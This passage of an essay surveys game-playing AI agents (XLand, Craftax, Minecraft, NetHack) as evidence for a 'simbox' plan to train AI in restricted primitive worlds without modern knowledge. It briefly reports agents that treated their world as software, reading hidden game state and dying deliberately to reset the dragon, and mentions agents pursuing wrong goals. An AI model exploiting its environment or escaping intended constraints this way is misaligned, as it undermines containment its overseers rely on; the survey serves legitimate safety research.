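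The version of the simbox plan with perhaps three very large worlds looks risky in this light. An agent raised in one village, however detailed, could learn that village's paths and people instead of how to find its way or make friends. Generating many villages would help, but someone would then have to check what the generator can produce. (Nor is skill on new levels enough. A later section describes Procgen agents that played competently while pursuing the wrong goal.)

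### Smaller and faster successors

DeepMind did not release XLand's code, so other researchers have had to build their own task spaces. XLand-MiniGrid (2023) is a fast, open version that replaces the three-dimensional landscape with a flat grid. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates tens of millions of puzzles in two-dimensional physics. The goal in every puzzle is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent controls motors and thrusters, and depending on the puzzle it might drive a car, walk on jointed legs or play pinball.

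Most random Kinetix puzzles are either trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues chose among them using learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves a puzzle half the time, and it is 0 when the agent always or never solves it. Two other methods, including the regret-based one that AdA's designers had adapted, did no better in Kinetix than choosing at random. Automatic task selection seems necessary in rich task spaces, but a method that works in one space may fail in another.

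After five billion training steps, the Kinetix agent could solve most of the small handmade puzzles and some of the medium ones without having trained on them. On the large ones, its progress was slow and uneven. Fine-tuning gave better results. In one puzzle, a car has to back away from its target to get a run-up for a jump. An agent trained only on this puzzle never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent made the jump about 5% of the time before fine-tuning, and reliably after a little of it. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened in only 2 of their 74 handmade puzzles. In another puzzle, general training slowed the agent down.

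Craftax is closer to life in a low-technology world. It builds on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, in which a player has to gather wood, make tools and eventually mine diamonds. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some achievements come at the end of chains of up to eight steps. One version of Craftax reproduces Crafter but runs 250 times faster. The full version adds elements of NetHack, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists 43 actions and nine floors for it, compared with 17 actions and one floor for the simpler version.

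Winning the full game takes thousands of steps of exploring, crafting and fighting. In November 2025 the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025). This is only one benchmark, and the figure is old for a fast-moving field, but it is more relevant to the simbox plan than the success at Hide and Seek, because agents in a simbox would have to build on what they had made or discovered for far longer than two minutes.

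By 2026 the same ideas had spread to very different systems. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) used generated racetracks and automatic switching between tasks to train a drone controller that can fly tracks it has never seen, in simulation and in real flight. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a language model to use software tools and dropping tasks that the model always or never solves, much as XLand's filter did. That model had already learned from a vast amount of text, so its success is not evidence that the method would work without modern knowledge. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, report that agents acting in simulated or physical spaces still struggle in new environments, even ones that share much of their structure with the training environments.

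### What "generally capable" means

Stooke and colleagues define general capability as failing completely on as few tasks as possible, being competent on as many as possible, and preferring breadth to narrow expertise. This definition is sensible but applies only to tasks within XLand. The number of such tasks is astronomical mainly because a few parts can be combined in so many ways. There are four shapes, three colours and a handful of relations, and an agent that has mastered "near", "on", "see" and "hold" has most of what it needs for any XLand task. Consistent with this, agents coped well with new combinations of familiar parts, but badly with a chasm or with a type of tool they had hardly ever encountered.

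It is also hard to say exactly how far the skill extends. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) observes that researchers have put a lot of effort into training agents for unseen tasks and surprisingly little into evaluating how well the agents generalise. Results on a large set of held-out tasks are good evidence of how an agent will perform on other tasks from the same generator, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on anything else.

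The XLand results are encouraging for the simbox proposal because exploration, simple tool use, some cooperation and quick learning by experiment all developed in worlds with no modern knowledge to leak. This supports a modest version of premise 2, that the ability to learn and solve problems does not depend on modern facts. But none of the XLand tasks involved conversation or reading, since the agents received their goals in code, and none required a scientific theory or a project lasting longer than about half an hour. These are the abilities that would make an agent useful outside its world, and they are also where general skill is hardest to separate from knowledge. An agent can learn to stack cubes without any facts about our world, but learning to read requires a language, and a simbox would need a source for one rich enough for science.

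## Minecraft agents and where their knowledge came from

Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a common test of whether an agent can carry out a long project. The player starts with nothing in a newly generated world and normally works through 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Most of these depend on earlier ones, and some require several of the same item. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, according to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). At 20 actions a second, that is about 24,000 actions.

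Several systems have found diamonds in Minecraft, but they received very different amounts of imported knowledge. Finding a diamond is therefore a useful measure of what an agent can do without any.

### Why trial and error struggles

An agent that starts with random weights may never get its first log. Breaking one by hand means holding down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 actions in a row. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that an agent that attacks at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, even if it is already facing a tree. If it stood there and kept trying, it would need more than three billion years on average. It gets no reward until it succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from.

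The length of the chain makes the task even harder. An agent that managed each of the 12 steps half the time would get a diamond in about one attempt in 4,000, and even at 90% per step it would still fail most of the time. It can also die on the way, and it can't memorise a route because every attempt takes place in a new world.

### Learning from play alone

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learned from its own play, with no recordings of people and no language model. At its centre is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. At every step t, the world model does four things:

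1. It compresses what the agent observes (a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the inventory, and levels such as health and hunger) into a short code, zₜ.
2. It updates a running memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
3. It guesses the current code from the memory alone, without using the new picture. Training brings the guess and the real code closer together.
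4. It uses the memory and the code to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

Once the guesses are good, the world model can run without the game by treating each guess as the next observation. DreamerV3 practises this way, imagining 16 steps ahead from moments in its stored experience. One network, the actor, chooses the imagined actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. When a sequence turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose those actions. The agent also keeps playing the real game, which supplies new experience for the world model.

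Hafner and colleagues ran the training ten times, for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. Every run found diamonds. None of the three older algorithms they tried in the same environment did, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe. But DreamerV3 still found diamonds only rarely. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives a success rate of 0.4% of episodes at the end of training, or one in 250, with each episode lasting up to 30 minutes. With roughly one point for each item, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 out of 12, compared with 5.1 to 7.1 for the older algorithms.

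DreamerV3 used no modern knowledge, but its designers did simplify the game. They made blocks break much faster and let the agent craft an item with a single action instead of dragging ingredients around a menu. They argue that learning to hold down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, which seems fair.

The rewards helped the agent more. DreamerV3 discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or less than 3%, of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The agent instead learns from the point it gets for each of the 12 items, which the designers chose because they lead to a diamond. In effect, this gives it an outline of the route. A simbox could reward progress in the same way, but success would then be weaker evidence that an agent could find a route on its own.

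Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's world model on 14 varied tasks. They found that DreamerV3 relied mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting reward. This is encouraging for Cannell's plan because any world, however primitive, supplies observations to learn from.

### Learning from recordings of people

Baker and colleagues gave their agent, VPT, the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player and did not speed up digging. When it started from random weights, it never learned to collect logs reliably, even with a reward for each item in the chain. They overcame this by first training it to imitate people.

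Online videos of Minecraft are plentiful, but they don't show which keys the players pressed, so the team paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. The team then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept the cleanest 70,000 or so, used the network to label the actions in them, and trained an agent to imitate those actions.

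The imitator played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Smaller models that trained on less than about 5,000 hours of video made none. Fine-tuning on videos of the early game helped, and reinforcement learning then helped most. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found a diamond almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. People with the same goal did these 57%, 15% and 12% of the time.

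The videos mattered mostly because they made trial and error workable. An agent that already tends to hit trees and open crafting tables will sometimes reach the next step by chance, and reinforcement learning can build on that. Without a penalty for straying too far from the imitator's behaviour, the agent practised earlier skills but forgot later ones before they became useful, and it got no further than crafting tables.

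Dreamer 4 learned from far fewer recordings and never practised in the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a larger world model on 2,541 hours of contractors' play, then let the agent practise inside it. They describe this as 100 times less data than VPT used, but that counts all 270,000 hours of VPT's video. VPT trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4. Using a mouse and keyboard, with an hour for each attempt, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 attempts and got a diamond in 0.7%. It also had a plan of 25 instructions written by people, beginning with mining ten logs.

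The same experiments come close to measuring what pretrained knowledge is worth. The figures are for making an iron pickaxe:

- An agent that imitated the recordings from random weights succeeded in 0.6% of attempts.
- Starting instead from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, raised this to 11.2%.
- Starting from Dreamer 4's own world model, which had only ever seen Minecraft, raised it to 16.9%, before any practice in imagination.

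General knowledge from the internet therefore helped a lot, but a good model of the game helped more. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in design, and the world model trained on all the recordings while the Gemma 3 agent trained only on the most relevant parts. Still, it suggests that studying one world closely can make up for some of the missing internet knowledge.

Another of their experiments resembles a miniature restricted world. Besides its main landscape, Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, with their own scenery and materials. The researchers separated recordings of these from the rest. They also left out long free-play sessions, because knowledge could leak in if players had carried blocks back from the other dimensions. A world model trained only on the main landscape predicted the Nether poorly, so leaving out the footage kept the knowledge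 out. The researchers then added footage of both dimensions without the players' keypresses. With this footage, the model predicted the effects of actions there with roughly three-quarters of the benefit of having all the keypresses. Footage of a withheld subject could therefore teach an agent a lot, even without a record of the actions taken.

Recordings import knowledge, but it doesn't have to be knowledge the designer wants to withhold. A film of someone chopping down a tree mainly teaches how to chop down a tree. The risk comes from whatever else is on the screen. Baker and colleagues filtered out videos that showed players' faces or channel logos because this made training simpler, and a simbox designer would need to do the same to withhold facts about present-day people. A player might also show modern technology by building a redstone computer. It would be safer to pay people to play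 in a purpose-built world and tell them to build nothing modern. Based on the Baker team's figures, recorded play costs about $20 an hour, so the number of hours Dreamer 4 used would cost around $50,000.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to play Minecraft without further training. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, writes a short program to carry it out, and revises the program if it fails. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded, and if it did, Voyager saves the program in a library for later use. The programs control the player through Mineflayer, software that can walk to a place or mine a named material on command, so Voyager does not need to see the screen or hold down a button. It made iron tools in all three runs, after an average of 21 rounds of prompting,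 and diamond tools in one run within the limit of 160 rounds.

The team then removed or replaced parts of the system. With random tasks in place of GPT-4's suggestions, Voyager found 93% fewer kinds of item. Without the check on whether a task had succeeded, it found 73% fewer. Voyager found less than a fifth as many when GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, wrote the programs. Without the library, it made no diamond tools in three runs. In a separate test, Voyager had to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. It succeeded in two of three attempts without the library and in all three with it.

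GPT-4 evidently supplied a sensible order of tasks, working programs and fairly good judgement of success. These experiments don't separate its knowledge of Minecraft from its more general abilities, since every version still relied on a model that had read about the game. Renaming the items and changing the recipes would be a better test. GPT-4's mistakes do suggest that it was acting on prior expectations, some of them wrong. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

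For *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a version of its Gemini model, mainly on recordings of people playing a range of games. The agent sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. The team kept Minecraft out of this training. It then tested the agent on 50 Minecraft tasks, partly to see how far the agent could rely on Gemini's existing knowledge of the game, which a simbox designer would regard as contamination.

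The team also found it crucial to keep mixing Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay data, because this preserved abilities from pretraining such as reasoning and conversation. When SIMA 2 later teaches itself in a new game, Gemini sets the tasks and provides the rewards. An agent that learns from its own experience can therefore still acquire modern knowledge through its rewards.

### The agents of 2026

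In April 2025 Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, named killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome monster, as a bigger target for AI than obtaining diamonds (Scientific American, 2025). *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the work beyond obtaining diamonds into 14 milestones, including making diamond equipment and travelling to both of the other dimensions.

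*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four general-purpose coding agents that beat the game by killing the Ender Dragon. Each ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and controlled a player through Mineflayer. The researchers gave them a single paragraph about the game. The team had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times, and the run had cost about $520 at list prices. The paper also mentions two other dragon kills from 2026. One was by a Claude Opus 5 agent that used 37 tools made for Minecraft, and the other took place in a fixed world on the game's Peaceful setting.

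The Gemini 4 Argon result comes from a single run on the Easy setting, and Mineflayer gave the agents information that a human player would not have, such as which blocks lay behind solid rock. This kind of information also helped an agent in *EviCraft* (2026), which scored 139.6 when it was limited to what it could perceive and 176.8 when it could read the loaded state of the game. It did better with the game state in all ten worlds.

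Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and say that the run tests whether it could use this knowledge over a day-long task. The agents had difficulty doing so, and fought the dragon for hours before one pointed out that crystals on the surrounding pillars kept healing it, something human players are routinely told.

The agents solved some problems by general reasoning. To find the portal to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes, which fly towards the portal, recorded their directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was only 43 metres from the portal room. But the agents also treated their world as software, an idea that a simbox is supposed to withhold. They read the dragon's internal state from the game, and when the dragon got stuck, all four deliberately jumped to their deaths so that the empty area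 would unload and the dragon would reset.

### What a primitive setting restricts

The table lists the systems roughly from least to most imported knowledge. Their success rates are not directly comparable because the controls and time limits differ.

| System | Source of knowledge | Amount of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Its own play; rewards for 12 items and easier controls | About 1,400 hours of play | Diamonds in every training run, but in only 0.4% of episodes |
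| Dreamer 4 | Recordings of people; a written sequence of tasks | 2,541 hours of recordings; no play in the real game | Diamonds in 0.7% of one-hour attempts |
| VPT | Online videos and recordings of people, then its own play | About 72,000 hours of video and 194,000 hours of play | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute attempts |
| Voyager | GPT-4 | No training; up to 160 rounds of prompting | Diamond tools in one of three runs |
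| SIMA 2 | Gemini; recordings of people playing other games | No training in Minecraft | Generalised to games it had not trained on |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Gemini 4 Argon | 27 hours of play | Killed the Ender Dragon in a single run |

As with NetHack, a primitive setting does not restrict what an agent knows if the agent uses a modern language model. Voyager, SIMA 2 and the agents that killed the dragon are good evidence of what language models can do in a long game, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a restricted world can produce general competence.

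DreamerV3 is the system most relevant to the proposal. It went further than the XLand agents because it had to use earlier tools to make later ones, and it needed no modern facts to do this. It therefore gives premise 2 somewhat more support than XLand did. But DreamerV3 learned only one route through one game, with rewards for reaching each stage, and by the end of training it completed that route only once in 250 episodes.

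The gap between that result and killing the dragon probably overstates the value of imported knowledge, because the systems also differed in computing power. DreamerV3 had 200 million weights and trained on one graphics processor for nine days. VPT needed 720 processors for about as long just to learn to imitate people, and training a model like Gemini 4 Argon takes far more. None of the systems in the table learned from play alone with resources on that scale, so these results can't show how far such an agent would get.

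## NetHack as a test of long-term play and discovery

NetHack gives players much less guidance than DreamerV3 got from its rewards in Minecraft. The game is longer, most of its rules are hidden, and one mistake can end it.

NetHack appears as letters and symbols on a text screen. The player has to fetch the amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back out and, according to *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), get through five difficult final levels. The player then wins by offering the amulet at the right altar, which players call ascending. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is permanent, so someone who dies on the last level has to start again in an unfamiliar dungeon.

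*BALROG* (2024), a paper that uses games to test language models, says that a winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Even over 40,000 turns, a player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake on each turn would survive less than 2% of the time.

### Learning the rules by dying

The dungeon contains hundreds of kinds of monster and object, which interact in ways that are hard to guess. Anyone who punches a cockatrice with bare hands instantly turns to stone. A player wearing gloves can wield a cockatrice corpse to turn other monsters to stone, but falling into a pit while wielding it turns the player to stone despite the gloves. Someone learning only from experience would probably lose a character to each of these dangers and then have to work out why.

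Other facts change from game to game. A ruby potion might heal the player in one game and cause blindness in the next, so memorising its effect doesn't help in later games. Methods for identifying items do carry over. For example, experienced players test an unknown wand by writing on the floor with it, because this identifies many kinds of wand.

People rarely work all of this out alone. *MiniHack the Planet* notes that they often take years to win for the first time, even though they consult the NetHack Wiki. Many also read the game's source code to learn how to beat it, which *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes as almost a rite of passage. An agent that starts with random weights has neither the wiki nor the source code, so it has to discover the rules through play, much as an agent in a simbox would.

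The comparison with people is a bit unfair to such an agent. Someone who has read the source code knows things about the dungeon that a player might never discover by playing, and some of that knowledge ends up in the guides. It is unclear how well people would do at NetHack if they learned only by playing.

### Hand-written bots and learned agents

Küttler and colleagues chose NetHack because it is complex but runs fast. They trained their first agents by reinforcement learning and also tried adding a reward for novelty through random network distillation. In this method, one network with fixed random weights converts each observation into numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts poorly when an observation is unlike any the agent has met before, and its error becomes the extra reward. The method would suit a simbox because it requires no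 outside knowledge, but the agents succeeded only in the early stages of the game.

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, hosted a NetHack competition in 2021 in which entrants could either train an agent or write a bot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Entries played the full game, which has 121 possible actions at each step according to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). The organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), says that the bots beat the learned agents by a large margin. The best bots' median game score was more than four times as high, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). No entry came close to winning the game, which the organisers put down to its difficulty and complexity.

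The winning bot, AutoAscend, tracks the state of the game and follows a simple overall plan. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes how it stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. Characters gain experience mainly by killing monsters, so waiting makes them strong enough to survive further down. This plan would be hard to learn by trial and error because the benefit comes thousands of turns later, but AutoAscend's developers could write the rule themselves. The bot's results still depended heavily on its starting character, and it did best with the Valkyrie, a strong fighter.

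According to *BALROG*, agents that learn from scratch struggle because rewards are rare, games are extremely long, and it is difficult to tell which earlier action deserves the credit or blame. An agent that starves on level 8 may have wasted its food a thousand turns earlier. Chance also plays a large part, so an agent can make a good decision and die anyway.

Researchers then trained networks to imitate AutoAscend. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) supplied recordings of games played by the bot and by people, but only the bot's recordings included every action. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, researchers recorded new games by the bot and labelled the strategy it was following at each step, so that a network could learn to choose a strategy as well as a keypress. The resulting agents beat the median score of earlier neural networks by 127% when they learned only from recordings, and by 25% when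 they also practised in the game. They still fell well short of AutoAscend, and the researchers concluded that larger networks and more data would not be enough to catch up.

These networks received imported knowledge indirectly, by copying a bot written by people who had learned the game partly from guides. The networks played worse than the bot, probably in part because the recordings show its actions but not everything it was tracking when it chose them.

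### Scores of language models

BALROG tests language models on six games without further training. In NetHack, the model receives a text description of its character's surroundings, possessions and condition, and chooses an action. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, a single game can involve thousands of these choices.

BALROG bases its measure of progress on human games. The researchers worked out how often people who had reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. As BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page explains, an agent's score is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and experience level it reached, with 0% for the starting point and 100% for winning. A score of 20% means that about a fifth of the people who got that far went on to win. The agent's own chances are probably much worse, because most people who reach a deep level have built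 up a strong character on the way, whereas an agent can rush down the stairs and die on arrival.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. Models have improved a great deal since. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20.61% as the highest single-game score on BALROG's public leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved it in the best of five games.

Scores also depend heavily on what a model can do with one command. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 1.78% when it chose individual keypresses and 4.64% when it could call ready-made skills written as code. With the skills, it reached dungeon level 5.7 on average instead of 1.5, and each game cost about $6 instead of $50. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, scored 2.88% with the skills, which was higher than GPT-5's score with keypresses.

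On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes this as the first recorded win by an agent based on a language model. Playing as a Valkyrie, it came fairly close on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns. GPT-6 Astra wrote all of the software connecting it to the game, which Kenny had previously thought a person would have to design with great care.

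Two months later, Ryan and colleagues announced a system that finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of random seeds, the numbers NetHack uses to generate its dungeons. AI agents describe parts of the task, and a search through possible games fills in the rest. The search can abandon a game that goes badly and try another, so permanent death hinders it much less than it hinders an agent with one life.

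### Knowing and playing

A language model can know a lot about NetHack and still play it badly. *BALROG* reports that models walked out of the dungeon shortly after starting, which ends the game immediately. When asked about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly explained what leaving would do. They also knew that rotten food could kill them, but eating it was a common cause of death. Kenny saw much the same problem with later models, which could explain a particular monster well but failed to use that knowledge when it mattered.

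GPT-6 Astra's results suggest what was missing. Leaderboard agents have no tools and can see only the last 16 observations. In the winning game, the same model had files for its notes and programs for the tedious parts of play. It presumably started with about the same knowledge in both cases, so much of the improvement probably came from better ways to remember and act. But this isn't a controlled comparison. The character was favourable, and Kenny calls the run "Open book, including the source", so the model could also look up what it didn't know.

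Fox and colleagues tested the value of memory more directly. They gave a coding agent a log of everything it had seen and done, which it could search with programs, and let it play five games in a row. When the agent ran on GPT-5.6, its best score over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. On Kimi, a Chinese model, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. The log made little difference in the first game, when there were no past games to consult. All five games used the same random seed, so some of what the agent learned may have been about that particular dungeon. Still, the result suggests that a written record of past games is useful even to a model already trained on text about NetHack.

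### What a world without guides would lack

No known agent has started with random weights and won NetHack through experience alone. AutoAscend's developers wrote its strategy, and GPT-6 Astra had its training text and the game's source code. One bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. An agent could discover that method only if it suspected that chance in its world followed a formula.

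That is not strong evidence that such an agent can't succeed, because learning from scratch is also improving quickly. Ten months after the 18% result in Craftax, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reported 71% for an agent with only 14 million weights that learned entirely from 20 billion steps of its own play.

In some games, learning from practice works better than learning from text. Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player climbs a tower of monsters. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that language models won at most 20% of runs at the highest difficulty. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of the game and trained for a month on a desktop computer. It won 90 of 100 runs at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. But it played 13.8 million games to reach that level, and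 it could look ahead in a simulator that already contained the rules. An agent in a simbox would have far fewer lives and would have to work out the rules itself.

Games with undisclosed rules test discovery better than NetHack does for models that have read NetHack guides. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such puzzle games, and Fox and colleagues found that a searchable log raised scores on it by an average of 18 percentage points. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game, then searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34% without the log.

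This method relies on some of the concepts that a simbox withholds. Across all ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, including the log, and 38.3% when it could also search them and run Python programs. An agent that had never heard of programming could keep a diary but could not write code to analyse it. Designers might partly make up for this by building a good memory into the agent, as AdA's designers did.

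The inhabitants of a restricted world could develop a written culture by writing their own guides. Cannell's parallel copies could also learn from each other's deaths through their shared memory. But NetHack's players built up their guides over decades, and Cannell's limit on the number of generations in an early world would leave little time for such a culture to develop.

Designers could instead write their own handbook to the world's magic. It would contain no modern knowledge, but it would leave the agents less to discover. It might also help less than expected. When Epoch AI gave language models a detailed strategy guide to another card game, Earthborne Rangers, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more of its 21 objectives and remained far behind an expert human player, who completed about 20.

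## Carrying skill out of the training world

Skill at magic or card games is of little use to a developer unless some of it transfers to other work. In the later version of the simbox plan, the agent itself enters the real world, so its skills would have to work there too. Cannell would usually keep only the agent's design, but he still needs to know whether skill in a low-technology world reflects general ability or is specific to that world.

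### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the gain on a new task that comes from earlier training on a different one, compared with starting fresh. One way to measure it is to give a previously trained system and a fresh one the same amount of training on the new task (possibly none), and then subtract their scores:

gain = P(with earlier training) − P(without it)

Another way is to compare how much training each needs to reach the same score:

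speed-up = T(fresh) / [T(earlier) + T(new)]

T(fresh) is the amount of training a fresh system needs on the new task. T(earlier) is the amount of earlier training, and T(new) is the amount the previously trained system still needs on the new task. A speed-up above 1 means the earlier and new training together total less than a fresh system would need. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ratio for language models.

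*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fresh language model took 25,000 training steps to reduce its prediction error to a certain level. Another model first trained for 500 steps on an artificial grammar, then reached the same level after about 15,755 steps on ordinary text. The second model needed 35% fewer steps in total, a speed-up of 25,000 / (500 + 15,755), or about 1.54. Each step on the artificial grammar replaced about 18 steps on text.

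The two measures can give conflicting results. XLand's general agent gained 68 points over fresh agents after brief fine-tuning, but it had already trained for 200 billion steps, so its speed-up on any single task was probably far below 1. The gain matters more for a simbox, because developers would do the earlier training anyway to run their tests.

A good score in an unfamiliar setting is not enough to show transfer, since a system without the earlier training might have scored nearly as well. How unfamiliar the setting is also matters. The agents in XLand and Procgen faced new tasks or levels built from familiar parts. A different game may have other rules and controls, no simulator matches real-world physics exactly, and a mathematics problem may have no world to act in.

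### From one game to another

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes playing one game well from transferring that skill to another. In one experiment it describes, a four-billion-parameter model learned from hand-written programs that played two or three browser games. When tested on two new games, the model outperformed the alternatives only on the first task in each, succeeding in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives.

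*GameWAM* (2026) tests transfer between more similar worlds. Its developers trained an agent in Minecraft and ran it unchanged in VoxeLibre, a free game that closely resembles Minecraft but looks and behaves somewhat differently. In 20 attempts at each task, the agent chopped down a tree 85% of the time and placed a block 80% of the time, but killed a cow only 10% of the time. The developers had to translate its actions into VoxeLibre's controls, and they left out tasks involving menus because the two games' menus differ so much. They present the result as a diagnostic rather than evidence of broad transfer, which seems right.

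Other agents are built to work across many games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to imitate 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. *Game-TARS* (2025) has its agent move the mouse, click and press keys in every game, so nobody has to redefine the controls for a new one. This makes sense for transfer but is awkward for a simbox, because an agent that moves a mouse pointer is already operating a computer. A designer could instead give agents the same simulated body in every world.

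All of these agents seem to have started from recorded play, hand-written programs or a pretrained model, as *SIMA 2* did. They show that skill can transfer between games, but not that an agent could acquire transferable skill without imported knowledge. XLand comes closest to showing that, since its agents played Hide and Seek without having trained on it, although they had the same body, physics and objects as in training.

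### Into the physical world

In the best-known case of a skill transferring from simulation to the real world, OpenAI trained a robot hand's control and vision networks only in simulation, and the physical hand then solved a real Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

Skill learned in a simulator may not transfer to the real world because the simulator is always slightly wrong. If the real cube has a friction of 0.6 but the network trains only at 0.5, it can learn one exact grip that may fail on the real cube. Training can instead use a different friction between 0.3 and 0.9 on each attempt. No single grip works best across that whole range, so the network does better if it starts to turn the cube, senses whether it is slipping and adjusts. The real cube's friction falls within the range, so the network can adjust to it in the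 same way.

Ordinary training optimises a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) to maximise the reward R(π, ξ₀) for one guess ξ₀ at the physics. Randomised training maximises the average of R(π, ξ) over many settings ξ. A network with memory can also work out which setting it is in during an attempt. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of this when their networks with memory adapted to the physics during testing. Their method, automatic domain randomization, also produced increasingly difficult environments, much as XLand's task selection did.

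The hand learned these skills without recordings of people, but its network learned only how to handle the cube. An existing algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The engineers also had to know which properties to vary, because varying friction, however widely, does not prepare a network for a phenomenon that the simulator leaves out.

This creates a conflict for a simbox, because a world whose physics differs more from ours reveals less about ours, but physical skills learned there are less likely to work here. Knowing how to grip a wet stone is not very dangerous, so a reasonable compromise would be to make weight and friction realistic, vary them widely, and invent the chemistry.

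*D2E* (2025) instead trained a model on about 1,300 hours of desktop screen recordings paired with keyboard and mouse actions, then adapted it to robot tasks. A network had inferred some of the actions from online videos. The model succeeded in 96.6% of tasks on LIBERO, which tests object handling, and 83.3% on CANVAS, which tests navigation. LIBERO's robot arm is simulated, and both scores combine what the model learned from desktop data with what it learned from robot data, so they do not measure the transfer by themselves. A simbox designer would also be especially unlikely to include recordings of people using computers, because they show modern technology.

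### From games to mathematics

Two projects from 2025 report that training on simple games made language models better at mathematics. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that handles text and images. In one game, Snake, the model saw a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the other, Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

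The model's average score on three sets of mathematics questions with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6% after it was trained on both games. A version of the same model trained on mathematics problems scored 50.1%. The table shows Xie and colleagues' results from training on Snake alone and changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic and reasoning about 3D scenes |
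|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
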